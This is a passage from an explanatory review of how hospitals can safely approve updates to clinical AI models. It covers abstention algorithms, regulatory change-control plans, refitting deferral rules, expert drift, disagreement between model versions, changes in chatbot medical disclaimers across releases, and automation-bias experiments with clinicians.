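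The newest version has not been used yet, so its bound has to come from data the developer kept out of training, or from cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The algorithm bases the bounds for older versions on patients from the last few rounds. Feng found that excluding poor versions usually worked better than giving them less weight, since models tend to get worse over time.

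The strategies differ mainly in two assumptions: how often the developer's new versions are improvements, and how well past performance predicts future performance. Four of them show the range:

- Abstain always ignores every version.
- Blind approval switches to the newest version at once, provided that it passed the exclusion step.
- Repeated tests chooses the version with the lowest upper bound, which suits a stable population.
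- MarkovHedge, an existing algorithm, spreads its weight over abstention and several versions in case the best choice changes. This suits a population that shifts often.

### How the weights change

All the strategies start with equal weight. After each round, the algorithm calculates

new weight = old weight × exp(−λ × loss)

for each strategy, and then divides by the total so that the weights add up to 1. The learning rate λ controls how strongly the weights respond to the latest losses.

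Take just two strategies, abstain always with a loss of 0.10 per round and blind approval with a loss of 0.20. Let λ be 1.6, which was the average in Feng's simulations. After ten rounds, the ratio of blind approval's weight to abstention's is

exp(−1.6 × 10 × 0.10) = exp(−1.6) = 0.20,

so the weights are about 0.83 for abstaining and 0.17 for blind approval.

| Rounds completed | Weight on abstaining | Weight on blind approval | Expected loss in the next round |
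|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.146 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.131 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.104 |

If each round lasts three months, ten rounds would take two and a half years. During that time, about a third of patients would get a prediction from a version with twice the loss of abstaining, and the average loss would be 0.134.

The exclusion step would usually act sooner, because a version with a loss of 0.20 should soon fail to meet a limit of 0.12. The weights matter most when each new version looks good in the developer's own data and then does badly in use. By the time a version has built up a poor record, it has already been replaced by the next one under blind approval. A higher λ would shift the weights faster, but it would also make them respond more to chance differences between small batches of patients.

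### The guarantee on average risk

Feng proves that the average risk over all rounds is at most the abstention cost plus a margin chosen in advance, whatever versions the developer proposes. The simulations used a margin of 60% of the abstention cost. For an abstention cost of 0.10, the limit would be 0.16, which is above the 0.134 in the example.

The guarantee works because abstain always is one of the strategies and its loss is known. A classical result on this kind of reweighting shows that the average risk is at most

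(λδ + ln(m) / T) / (1 − exp(−λ)),

where δ is the abstention cost, m the number of strategies and T the number of rounds. The term ln(m) / T is the cost of searching among the strategies, which falls as the rounds go by.

With an abstention cost of 0.15, ten strategies and 50 rounds, this formula's lowest ceiling is 0.30, at a learning rate of 0.70. Feng derives a tighter bound by using the exclusion step and a limit on how fast the population can change. This bound gives the same ceiling at a learning rate nearly three times as high, at least with unlimited monitoring data, so the system can adopt good updates much sooner.

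A hospital that always abstained would have an average risk of δ, if δ is the true loss from abstaining. The algorithm only guarantees an upper limit on average risk that is higher than δ, but its risk could be much lower than δ when the updates are good. Whether it is worth using therefore depends on how often updates are good.

The proof also assumes that no version's risk rises by more than a fixed amount from the recent rounds to the next, though the population can change, even in response to the model. In the simulations this amount equalled the abstention cost, so a version's risk could jump from 0.10 to 0.20 in one round. An overnight change in the definition of a disease could easily exceed this limit. The proof further assumes that the patients used for monitoring are a random sample of current patients, with correct outcomes, and that the abstention cost stays constant.

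### Four simulations

Feng tested the algorithm in four simulations, each with 50 rounds and 75 labelled cases per round. The developer refitted a logistic regression in every round. The penalty for abstaining equalled the risk of the first version.

| Simulation | Changes in the population | Quality of new versions | Abstention by the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted shifts | A shift whenever the repeated-tests strategy approved a version | Worse than abstaining after each shift | Increased |
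| Small, frequent shifts | A small random change every four rounds | Varied with the amount of training data | Stayed steady |
| Reliable developer | None | Improved over time | Decreased |
| Unreliable developer | None | Mostly harmful | Decreased |

No fixed strategy did well in all four simulations. Repeated tests did well in the two stable populations and badly under targeted shifts, while MarkovHedge did the opposite. With 12 strategies to choose from, the algorithm matched or beat the best fixed strategy in each simulation. It won most clearly under small, frequent shifts, where it found an intermediate strategy that suited the data better than any standard one.

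These results are encouraging for the method, since someone choosing an approval policy can't know which situation they will face. But the simulated populations stayed within the limit on change, and every case had a correct outcome. The simulations can't show how much protection would remain if either assumption failed.

### Hospital records and restaurant reviews

The clinical test used MIMIC-IV, a database with records of over 40,000 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. Feng simulated a developer who used a model to predict deaths in hospital and retrained it every quarter on the previous two years of data. The penalty for abstaining was 0.10.

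Leaving the first model unchanged would have been a mistake, as its risk rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. Blind approval had the lowest average risk, at 0.075, while learning-to-approve and repeated tests both reached about 0.08. Learning-to-approve's weights moved steadily towards blind approval, which was correct because this developer's updates were good, but its risk was slightly higher while it was learning. MarkovHedge did poorly because it abstained too often.

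Patients in this test needed little protection, since the updates were helpful and the drift was slow. To protect privacy, the database's curators had shifted the dates of each patient's records at random within a year, which would have smoothed out any sudden change. The test therefore shows that the option to abstain has little downside when updates are good, but it is much weaker evidence of how well abstention protects patients from a bad update.

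The data drifted faster in a test on Yelp reviews from 2008 to 2018. The model predicted each review's rating, from one to five stars, based on its text, and the developer trained a new version every month. The average error of an unchanged model rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. An abstention counted as an error of one star. Repeated tests did best this time. Restaurant reviews are a poor substitute for patients, but a different method did best in each test, and the algorithm came close to the best both times.

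### Random abstention

Within each round, the algorithm abstains with the same probability for every patient, regardless of how hard the case is. Chow's rule instead abstains on the cases where the model is least likely to be right.

The difference can be large. Imagine a version that is wrong about 5% of patients in an easy half of the population and 35% in a hard half, or 20% overall. If abstaining costs 0.10, the average losses are:

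| Policy | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Predict for everyone | 0.200 |
| Abstain for a random half | 0.150 |
| Abstain for everyone | 0.100 |
| Abstain for the hard half | 0.075 |

With a single version, random abstention always gives a result between predicting for everyone and abstaining for everyone. It limits the damage from a bad version, but it can't combine the strengths of the model and the clinician the way a good deferral rule does. A system could use Feng's algorithm to decide how many predictions to withhold and a case-level rule to decide which ones. Feng did not test this combination, and the case-level rule would depend on a version that nobody has yet shown to be reliable.

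One advantage of random abstention is that the patients for whom this algorithm abstains could serve as a holdout set for later updates, provided the hospital gives them ordinary care and not extra tests. They are a random sample, unlike patients deferred because their cases are difficult.

### Late outcomes

The algorithm needs the true outcomes of one batch of patients before it can adjust the weights for the next. This is feasible for deaths in intensive care, which usually become known within days or weeks, but much harder for cancer. Feng and colleagues describe a blood test for early cancer that its developer was evaluating against doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. A developer who released a new version every month could release 30 before the outcomes for the first were complete.

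The test's result may also influence which patients doctors investigate, and therefore who gets a diagnosis. The monitoring data would then have the same bias as the records used for naive updating. Feng rules this out by assuming that correct outcomes are available for a representative sample. Feng also excludes models that predict the effect of a treatment, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

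Detecting drift when outcomes are few or delayed was still an open problem in 2026. Rotalinti and colleagues list it among the main research challenges, and describe methods for updating models safely and transparently as immature. This is another reason to doubt that a hospital can recognise a harmful update in time. The exclusion step partly compensates by withholding a version until there is enough evidence in its favour, without waiting for evidence of harm. But for the newest version, that evidence comes from the developer's own data, which may be biased too.

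### A fixed cost for the clinician

Feng suggests that hospitals could refer patients to human experts or order more tests when the system abstains. The algorithm doesn't measure how well this works and, like Chow's rule, applies the same penalty to every abstention.

If the loss assigned to abstaining is wrong, the algorithm can move patients towards the worse option. In the worked example, the algorithm used a loss of 0.10 for abstaining and increased abstention from 50% to 83% of patients. If the clinicians' decisions actually had an average loss of 0.25, the true loss after ten rounds would be about 0.24, compared with 0.20 if the system had predicted for everyone. The recorded loss would still have fallen throughout, and the guarantee would have appeared to hold.

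The rise in abstention could increase the cost, since clinicians would have to decide 83 of every 100 cases instead of 50. A hospital could measure the clinicians' errors in each round and treat their decisions as another candidate with an uncertain risk. That would be more realistic, but the proof depends on the cost being fixed and known.

### Averages and subgroups

The guarantee covers average risk, so a version can satisfy it and still be dangerous for a minority of patients. Suppose a version makes errors on 50% of patients in a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and on about 5% of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 9.5%, which is below an abstention cost of 0.10, so given enough data the algorithm would choose this version over abstaining. The guarantee also averages over time, so good rounds can offset bad ones.

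Feng acknowledges that a real system would need to track several measures, such as sensitivity, specificity and performance in different groups. The earlier policies of Feng and colleagues do part of this by allowing any number of measures, including accuracy in each subgroup, and requiring an update to be non-inferior on all of them. However, a small group provides few patients for each test, so a good update could wait a long time for approval. These policies also have no option to abstain, so neither paper's experiments combine abstention with checks on several measures.

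### Rules on changing an approved model

Regulators have since adopted the idea of agreeing on a policy for updates in advance. The FDA's version is the predetermined change control plan, which a manufacturer submits with its application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application for each one. The FDA accepted some of these plans before a 2022 law explicitly authorised it to do so, according to *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

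The FDA's current guidance for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which revises a December 2024 version. It recommends, but does not require, that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact.

The FDA has not finished its broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. It published a draft in January 2025, with a notice in the Federal Register that the draft was not yet for implementation (FDA, 2025). In October 2026, the agency made finishing the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

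In the European Union, the AI Act adds rules to existing medical device law. Rotalinti and colleagues, writing in April 2026, expected the Act to class most medical AI as high-risk. High-risk systems need a formal conformity assessment before they go on the market, and their providers and the organisations that use them have continuing duties. The Act came into force in August 2024, and at the time of the review its requirements were due to take effect in stages until August 2027.

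In August 2026, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), through which national regulators coordinate their rules, published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*. The document limits planned changes to the device's original intended use, so retraining on newer data could qualify, but a new medical purpose would not. Manufacturers should set statistically sound and clinically meaningful numerical criteria in advance, and should have a way to block any change that fails them. They can make the same change everywhere or adapt the model to each hospital, and software can make some changes automatically. Changing the plan itself will usually require a new authorisation.

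Two of the recommendations could limit bio-creep. The first is that manufacturers show that an updated device still meets the performance requirements of the previously authorised one. The second is that, where relevant, they test the changes together as well as separately. Because a regulator authorises the plan and not each update, the first recommendation appears to require comparing each update with the original device. This would resemble Baseline, which prevents performance from falling below that of the original model but allows a manufacturer to lose later improvements.

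Such a plan also restricts the developer more than Feng's algorithm does. The algorithm accepts any new version and relies on monitoring to limit the damage, whereas IMDRF expects the manufacturer to describe each type of change and its limits beforehand. If a change fails its test, the manufacturer keeps the previous version in use. That is sensible if the previous version still works well, but the manufacturer may have proposed the change because that version was getting worse.

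The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) agreed on five guiding principles with the FDA and Health Canada, and published them as *Predetermined change control plans for machine learning-enabled medical devices*. The principles are not binding, and some countries do not accept change control plans at all. Australia's regulator has issued draft guidance, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

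The expert group that the MHRA convened (Rotalinti and colleagues) says manufacturers should have the main responsibility for monitoring, with regulators enforcing it through audits and reporting duties. The group recommends setting one threshold for a warning and a higher one for action. A slow, minor decline in a screening system might need only closer monitoring and a planned recalibration. After a sudden, severe decline in a system that diagnoses or prioritises patients, the manufacturer may have to suspend it while investigating. Suspending the model means it abstains for every patient at once, so a hospital needs enough clinicians to take over all of the model's cases at short notice.

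## Why a deferral rule has to be refitted after an update

An update can pass every approval test and still lead to worse decisions if the hospital leaves its deferral rule unchanged. The rule is fitted to one model and one group of clinicians, so an update, new staff or even a tiring shift can make it send the wrong cases to clinicians.

### A better model in a worse team

Suppose version 1 of a system would get 880 of 1,000 cases right on its own. It keeps the 700 cases where its confidence is above a set threshold and defers the other 300 to experts. Version 2 would get 900 right on its own, but its confidence scores are also higher. If the hospital doesn't change the threshold, version 2 keeps 850 cases and defers only 150.

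| System | Right among cases kept | Right among cases deferred | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 665 of 700 (95%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | 920 |
| Version 2, old threshold | 782 of 850 (92%) | 120 of 150 (80%) | 902 |
| Version 2, refitted threshold | 672 of 700 (96%) | 255 of 300 (85%) | 927 |

With the old threshold, the team makes 18 fewer correct decisions using version 2, the better model, than it did using version 1. Deferral has become almost useless, since version 2 would get 900 right on its own.

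The difference between the last two rows comes from the 150 cases that version 2 decides itself under the old threshold but defers to the experts under the new one. Subtracting one row from the other shows that version 2 gets 110 of them right (73%) and the experts 135 (90%). The experts help most on these cases, which the old threshold does not send to them.

A hospital could easily miss the damage if it doesn't measure team accuracy, because version 2 is more accurate in its own tests and leaves clinicians half as many cases to decide. The clinicians' accuracy falls from 85% to 80% because they now see a different set of cases, but the hospital might wrongly conclude that they have become less skilled.

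Refitting adds 150 referrals and 25 correct decisions, so it is worthwhile unless avoiding six referrals matters more than avoiding one error. If version 2 instead had lower confidence scores than version 1, the old threshold would send clinicians many cases that the model could have decided.

### What refitting takes

A rule trained together with the classifier is even easier to break. In Mozannar and Sontag's network, the system defers when the score for deferral is at least as high as the best score for any diagnosis. Suppose a patient's scores are 2.0 for disease, 0.3 for no disease and 2.2 for deferral, so the system defers. A developer then replaces the classifier but keeps the old deferral score. The new classifier gives 2.5 for disease and 0.8 for no disease. The gap between the two diagnoses is still 1.7, so the estimated probability of disease is still 85%. But 2.5 is higher than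 2.2, so the system now predicts disease instead of deferring.

To refit the rule, a hospital needs version 2's outputs, patient outcomes and expert decisions for the same cases. It can get the outputs by running version 2 on stored records, but expert decisions are harder to find because version 1 decided 700 of every 1,000 cases without an expert. If version 2's output is uncertain for some of those cases, the hospital can't tell from its records how well its experts would do on them. CoDoC's developers avoided this gap because radiologists had already read every image. A hospital without such readings may have to ask experts to decide a sample of the cases that version 1 decided alone.

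A simpler option is to choose a new threshold that defers the same share of cases as before. This needs no outcome data, and in the example it would restore the full 927. But in general it only keeps the workload steady. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested a similar adjustment on language models that review scientific papers. When each version accepted its own top 30% of papers, agreement between versions rose by 26 percentage points in one model family and 38 in another. The adjustment had no clear effect on how well the verdicts matched those of human reviewers.

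Thresholds can also go out of date without an update. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google mammography system that did well on 115,973 past mammograms from the UK's National Health Service. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, they found that the data had shifted and the threshold needed recalibrating.

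### Retraining and abstention in young people with diabetes

Bilionis and colleagues studied retraining and abstention together, using about 11,300 patient-weeks of records from four US datasets. The records came from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes who wore continuous glucose monitors. The model predicted whether a patient would have a high-risk week, meaning more than three episodes in which blood glucose stayed above 250 mg/dL for at least three hours.

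They divided each dataset into six batches by date, with each patient in only one batch, and compared four strategies:

- Full retraining used all earlier batches.
- Subset retraining used a random sample of earlier data, about the size of one batch.
- Last-batch retraining used only the most recent batch.
- No retraining kept the first model.

They tested each model on the next batch and on a fixed tenth of the patients. None of the models ranked patients well. Full and subset retraining did best, with average AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 to 0.62 for the other two methods.

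Between 0% and 7% of predictions flipped from one retraining to the next. The choice of model mattered more, because under full retraining, models with nearly equal performance disagreed with each other on about 20% to 32% of predictions. For many patients, the prediction therefore depended on which of these models the developer happened to pick.

The system abstained on patient-weeks that looked unfamiliar. For each week x, it calculated the average distance to the k most similar weeks in the training data,

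d(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x_j‖,

and gave no prediction if the distance was above a cut-off. Bilionis and colleagues set the cut-off to limit abstention to a fixed share of cases, such as 5%. A cut-off of this kind adjusts itself when the model changes, so coverage stays about the same. But retraining also changes the data that count as familiar. If a developer retrains only on the last batch, a patient who resembles those in earlier batches may suddenly look unusual.

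Abstention generally made predictions on the remaining cases more accurate and more stable, but its effect on fairness varied. In one dataset, it slightly improved AUROC and narrowed the gaps between income groups. In another, AUROC hardly changed, and one measure of the gap between age groups got worse while a second got better.

The system abstained in over a tenth of the weeks for 8.4% of patients from lower-income families, compared with 5.3% from higher-income families. The figures were 8.0% for patients whose parents had less education and 5.5% for those whose parents had more. These are shares of patients with frequent abstentions, so the difference in the abstention rate itself could be larger or smaller. The income difference is also small in absolute terms, at roughly eight patients if the two groups were about equal in size.

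The study's text and tables disagree in two places. According to the text, abstention fell more heavily on boys, but in the table the model abstained frequently for 6.8% of girls and 5.9% of boys. The text also states that last-batch retraining (on the latest patients) consistently widened the gaps between groups, but the table only partly supports this. The gaps did widen for age. For sex, last-batch retraining had the smallest gaps of all four strategies, both in true-positive rates (0.13, against 0.16 to 0.21) and in how often the model predicted a high-risk week. For parental education, its gaps were smaller than those of the model with no retraining.

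Older children were more likely than younger children to have unstable predictions after retraining (4.2% against 1.3%), but frequent abstention was less common among them (4.8% against 7.9%). This mismatch can happen because, as Zhu (2026) explains in *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, a measure of how unusual a case is doesn't measure how likely the model is to fail. A system that relies on it will interrupt clinicians for unusual but easy cases and miss confident errors on familiar but hard ones. In at least one of the diabetes datasets, though, many of the patients on whom the system abstained had unusually unstable predictions, so the distance measure helped somewhat.

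Bilionis and colleagues intended clinicians to review every case that received no prediction, but no clinicians took part in the study, so it can't show whether these patients would have received better decisions.

### When the experts change

A deferral rule can also go wrong while the model stays the same, if the clinicians' accuracy changes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity in reading mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. A rule based on their average accuracy would defer to them too little early in the morning and too much later.

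Their remedy is to let the expert's chance of being right depend on time. At time t, the system defers if

P_t(expert is right | x) ≥ P(model is right | x).

A separate deferral output for each point in the day can estimate the left side. So can a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from earlier cases. The network takes as input the current case and whether the expert was right on the last deferred case with a known answer.

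Mou and colleagues tested both methods on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over the working week. Average AUROC for the team rose from 0.792 with an ordinary deferral rule to about 0.837 with either method. The systems kept more cases for the model as the radiologist got tired. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real department would probably be smaller.

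They also replayed real people's answers to a simpler task, sorting small photographs. The recurrent network improved team accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points for three people, though the smallest gain could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from learning when each person usually got worse. In the simulated version of this task, removing all feedback on recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when a person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, which is when a hospital would most need it.

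The system can measure an expert's performance only on deferred cases. If it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it can't detect that the radiologist has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally just to check.

They also assume that the classifier doesn't change, so an update could mislead this method. In the example of 1,000 cases, the experts' accuracy on deferred cases fell from 85% to 80% because version 2 sent them different cases. A network that learns from recent outcomes might respond as if the experts were tired and defer even less, when it should defer more. The experiments don't measure how serious this would be, because the simulated experts' accuracy depended only on time, not on the difficulty of the case.

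### Learning the rule during use

A system could keep learning the deferral rule from new cases instead of refitting it after each change. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil et al., 2026) proposes a method for doing this when the available experts change over time. For each case, the system either makes the prediction itself or defers to one of the available experts. It then learns whether that choice was right, but not whether the alternatives would have been.

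The system has to try the alternatives to learn about them. It usually takes the option with the highest score, but for a small share of cases, γ, it chooses at random among all the options. Suppose γ is 5%, and the options are two diagnoses and three clinicians. Each option is then chosen at random in about 1% of cases, so about one patient in 100 would receive the diagnosis that the model considers less likely, purely so that the system could learn. A hospital might accept choosing a clinician at random, but it is unlikely to accept choosing a diagnosis that way.

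Dang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the method's total extra loss compared with the best single rule in hindsight grows no faster than T^(2/3), where T is the number of cases. The bound on the average extra loss per case shrinks like 1/T^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases. This is slow for a hospital that updates its model every few months. The best single rule may also be a poor standard if an update halfway through means that the cases before and after it need different rules.

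A hospital with good past records may be able to avoid random choices. *Learning-to-Defer in Non-Stationary Time Series via Switching State-Space Models* (Montreuil, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first uses an archive in which every available expert made a forecast to estimate which experts tend to be wrong together. When the system later consults one expert, it also updates its estimates for the others. If two experts' forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, consulting one removes 64% (the square of 0.8) of the variance in the estimate for the other. Experts can leave, return or join without a full refit.

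The method had the lowest average cost among nine tested on three real datasets. But it forecasts numbers over time, such as demand, and has not been adapted to diagnoses. A hospital would also need several clinicians' past judgements on the same cases, which few routine records contain.

Treatment raises another difficulty because a decision today affects which decisions are possible tomorrow. *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty* (Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compares deferring now with waiting one more step. In its example, a model recommends continuing with pills while a clinician would switch to an injection. If the pills are slowly failing, a rule based only on the next result may defer too late.

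Their method uses past records to estimate how patients respond to treatment and how those responses change over time. Because the estimates are uncertain, it simulates many plausible futures for the patient. It defers if the share of futures in which deferring now is better, even after subtracting a penalty c for the clinician's time, is above a threshold τ. For example, if τ is 0.6 and deferring now is better in 70 of 100 futures, the system defers.

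Joshi and colleagues designed their method for a fixed treatment model that a hospital may not be allowed to change, and the resulting deferral rule applies only to that model. If version 2 recommends different treatments, someone has to recalculate the rule. They can do so from existing records, without trying version 2 on patients first, but the result will be unreliable if version 2 recommends treatments that clinicians have rarely used, because the records contain little evidence about their outcomes.

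### Disagreement between versions

A simpler safeguard after an update is to keep version 1 running in the background and defer whenever the two versions disagree. This doesn't require outcomes or confidence scores. In the earlier example of 100 patients, both versions were right about 74 and both were wrong about nine. Only version 2 was right about 11, and only version 1 was right about six.

The disagreement rule sends 17 patients to clinicians, including all six for whom version 2 makes new errors. But version 2 was right about the other 11, or 65% of the group. Deferral improves accuracy only if the clinicians are right about more than 65% of these 17 patients. If they are right about 80%, team accuracy rises from 85% to 87.6%.

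This rule can also catch errors that the updated model makes confidently. In the earlier example of naive updating, version 1 gave a high-risk patient a score of 0.60 and version 2 gave a confident 0.24. Comparing the two versions would defer this patient to a clinician, whereas checking only version 2's confidence would not.

The number of referrals is hard to predict from the models' accuracy. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives the example of two models with accuracies of 90% and 91%, which can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that disagreement can't exceed the sum of the two error rates, and notes that two imperfect models can agree on every case. A hospital therefore has to run both versions on its own patients to find out how much work the rule would create. If version 1 keeps getting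 worse, the workload will grow, and version 2 will be right about a growing share of the referred cases.

The rule's serious weakness is that it misses errors the two versions share. It misses all nine patients about whom both versions were wrong, which is 60% of version 2's errors. If the versions had made their errors independently, they would have shared only about three (20% × 15% of 100), and the rule would have caught 12 of version 2's 15 errors instead of six. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows that two models with error rates of 10% and 5% share errors on 0.5% of cases if their errors are independent, and on 5% if the worse model also makes all of the better model's errors. Disagreement would expose 90% of the better model's errors in the first situation and none in the second.

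Successive versions of a model are likely to share many errors, because developers often train them on overlapping records with the same mistaken labels. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across different language models. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one set of tests and 60% in another, roughly double the baseline rates or more. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so this safeguard may weaken as models improve.

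Disagreement is therefore a reason to look at a case, but agreement doesn't prove that the answer is right. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about checking insurers' web pages, where disagreement between two models can put a case in the queue for human review but agreement isn't enough to close a case.

Disagreement may also be a sign that a whole model is failing. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses it to detect when new data are making a model less accurate. The method, D3M, aims to ignore changes in the data that don't reduce accuracy, and it worked on several datasets, including some from health care. Its detection rate varied between runs, and its guarantees depend on assumptions that a hospital can't fully check. Still, it could detect a failure sooner than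 a hospital would by waiting months for outcomes.

### Language models that vendors update

Patients and clinicians also ask medical questions of general language models, which vendors update on their own schedule. These models often add a warning or advise the user to see a doctor. Such messages have a similar purpose to deferral, but they aren't deferral because the model usually answers the question anyway. They can change a great deal from one release to the next.

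In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from several vendors 500 medical questions, three times each, and counted statements that the model was not a doctor or not qualified to give medical advice. The share of answers with such a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the one model from 2022 to 0.97% for the models from 2025. For medical images, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers. That could be reasonable if the remaining disclaimers appeared where the models were likely to be wrong, but the study didn't test whether they did. It also didn't count advice to see a doctor, so models that gave no disclaimer may still have referred people to one.

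*Evaluation of ChatGPT's reliability in answering questions about short stature* (Avancini and Longui, 2026) reports how often ChatGPT advised seeking medical care. The researchers asked it the same 36 questions about children's growth, each in three phrasings, on three occasions. GPT-4 gave this advice in 80.6% of answers at first and 85.2% three months later. A year after the start, GPT-4o gave it in 34.3%. Specialists scored a third of GPT-4o's answers higher than GPT-4's first answers and 18.5% of them lower, though the overall improvement was not statistically significant. If a clinic had used ChatGPT's advice to seek care to decide which questions to pass to a doctor, it would have passed on less than half as many after the update.

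Not all other models have moved in this direction. Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, asked 22 ChatGPT models to choose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care for 45 real descriptions of symptoms, ten times each. Newer models were not more accurate overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended more urgent care than necessary in 55% of its answers, o4-mini-high in 21%, and the later GPT-5.2 with reasoning in 48%. GPT-5.2 rarely recommended too little care, but would have sent many people to a doctor unnecessarily. Only two of the 45 cases were emergencies, so the study provides little evidence about missed emergencies.

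*Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 41 models from eight developers. The researchers wrote 19 mental health cases from the viewpoint of a clinician, a family member or the patient, and collected 35,055 answers. The models advised consulting a professional in 95% of answers to patients and families and 66% of answers to clinicians. Disclaimers showed no clear trend across model generations, but some neighbouring releases differed sharply.

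| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimers on mammograms (Sharma and colleagues) | GPT-4o, May 2024: 11.7% | GPT-4o, November 2024: 0% |
| Advice to seek care for growth questions (Avancini and Longui) | GPT-4: 85.2% | GPT-4o: 34.3% |
| More urgent care than necessary (Kopka and colleagues) | o4-mini-high: 21% | GPT-5.2 with reasoning: 48% |
| Disclaimers to patients (Flathers and colleagues) | Qwen 3.5 Plus: 91% | Qwen 3.7 Plus: 51% |
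| Disclaimers to patients (Flathers and colleagues) | Kimi K2.6: 27% | Kimi K3: 1% |
| Advice to clinicians to consult a professional (Flathers and colleagues) | Gemini 3.6 Flash: 79% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 54% |

The last row shows how often the model advised consulting a professional. Human coders agreed on whether it had done so for only 77% of answers, so small differences in this measure would mean little. The drop from 79% to 54% is probably too large to be explained by inconsistent coding, but it may not matter much, since these users were already clinicians.

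A hospital may not know that its vendor has changed the model. The two GPT-4o releases in the first row, for example, share a name. Flathers and colleagues could fix the exact version for only five of their 41 models. They accessed the others through a general name or version label, and vendors can update the models behind some of these without notice. A hospital that builds a deferral rule on such a model should use a fixed version if the vendor offers one. Otherwise, it can regularly rerun the same test cases and refit the rule when the answers or the share of cases referred to clinicians change.

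## How well clinicians decide the cases handed to them

Most tests of deferral take clinicians' answers from old records. This assumes that a clinician decides a deferred case as they would if the hospital had no AI system. The third premise of the argument for deferring, that clinicians do better than the model on the cases handed over, depends on this assumption.

The main reason to hide a doubtful prediction is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* summarises a 2023 experiment on this led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan. Clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model, and by about nine points when the model also explained its predictions. Because the explanations helped so little, Jabbour's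 group next tried hiding predictions.

### Hiding wrong predictions from clinicians

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. They used 45 cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, which has three common causes. Pneumonia is treated with antibiotics, heart failure with diuretics (drugs that remove fluid), and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease with steroids. A patient can have any combination of the three, or none, so each case requires three treatment decisions.

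Each clinician treated nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The remaining 134 used a system that hid the predictions likely to mislead them and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. These clinicians first had to confirm that a deferral was not evidence for or against the condition.

The table covers only the conditions for which the model's prediction was nearly always wrong.

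| Measure | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, when the condition was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, when the condition was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |

Hiding the predictions eliminated the increase in unnecessary treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Of every 100 needed treatments, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the system deferred. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

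They suggest two explanations. Despite the check at the start, some clinicians may have taken a deferral to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. Others may have favored the conditions that still had a score on the screen, because people tend to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. Clinicians also rated these cases as slightly harder than the ones they treated without AI.

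These figures are weaker evidence of harm than they appear. The rise in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the fall in treatment accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. The main outcome in the published plan was also diagnosis, not treatment. Hiding the predictions restored diagnostic accuracy almost completely, and the rise in missed diagnoses from 39% to 46% was not significant. Still, missed diagnoses and missed treatments both rose, so a hospital should at least check for missed treatments after introducing deferral.

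Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before were much less affected. Among these 78 people, missed treatments rose from 35% without AI to 37% with deferral, and overall accuracy stayed at 61%. Among the 181 without such experience, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43% and accuracy fell from 64% to 55%.

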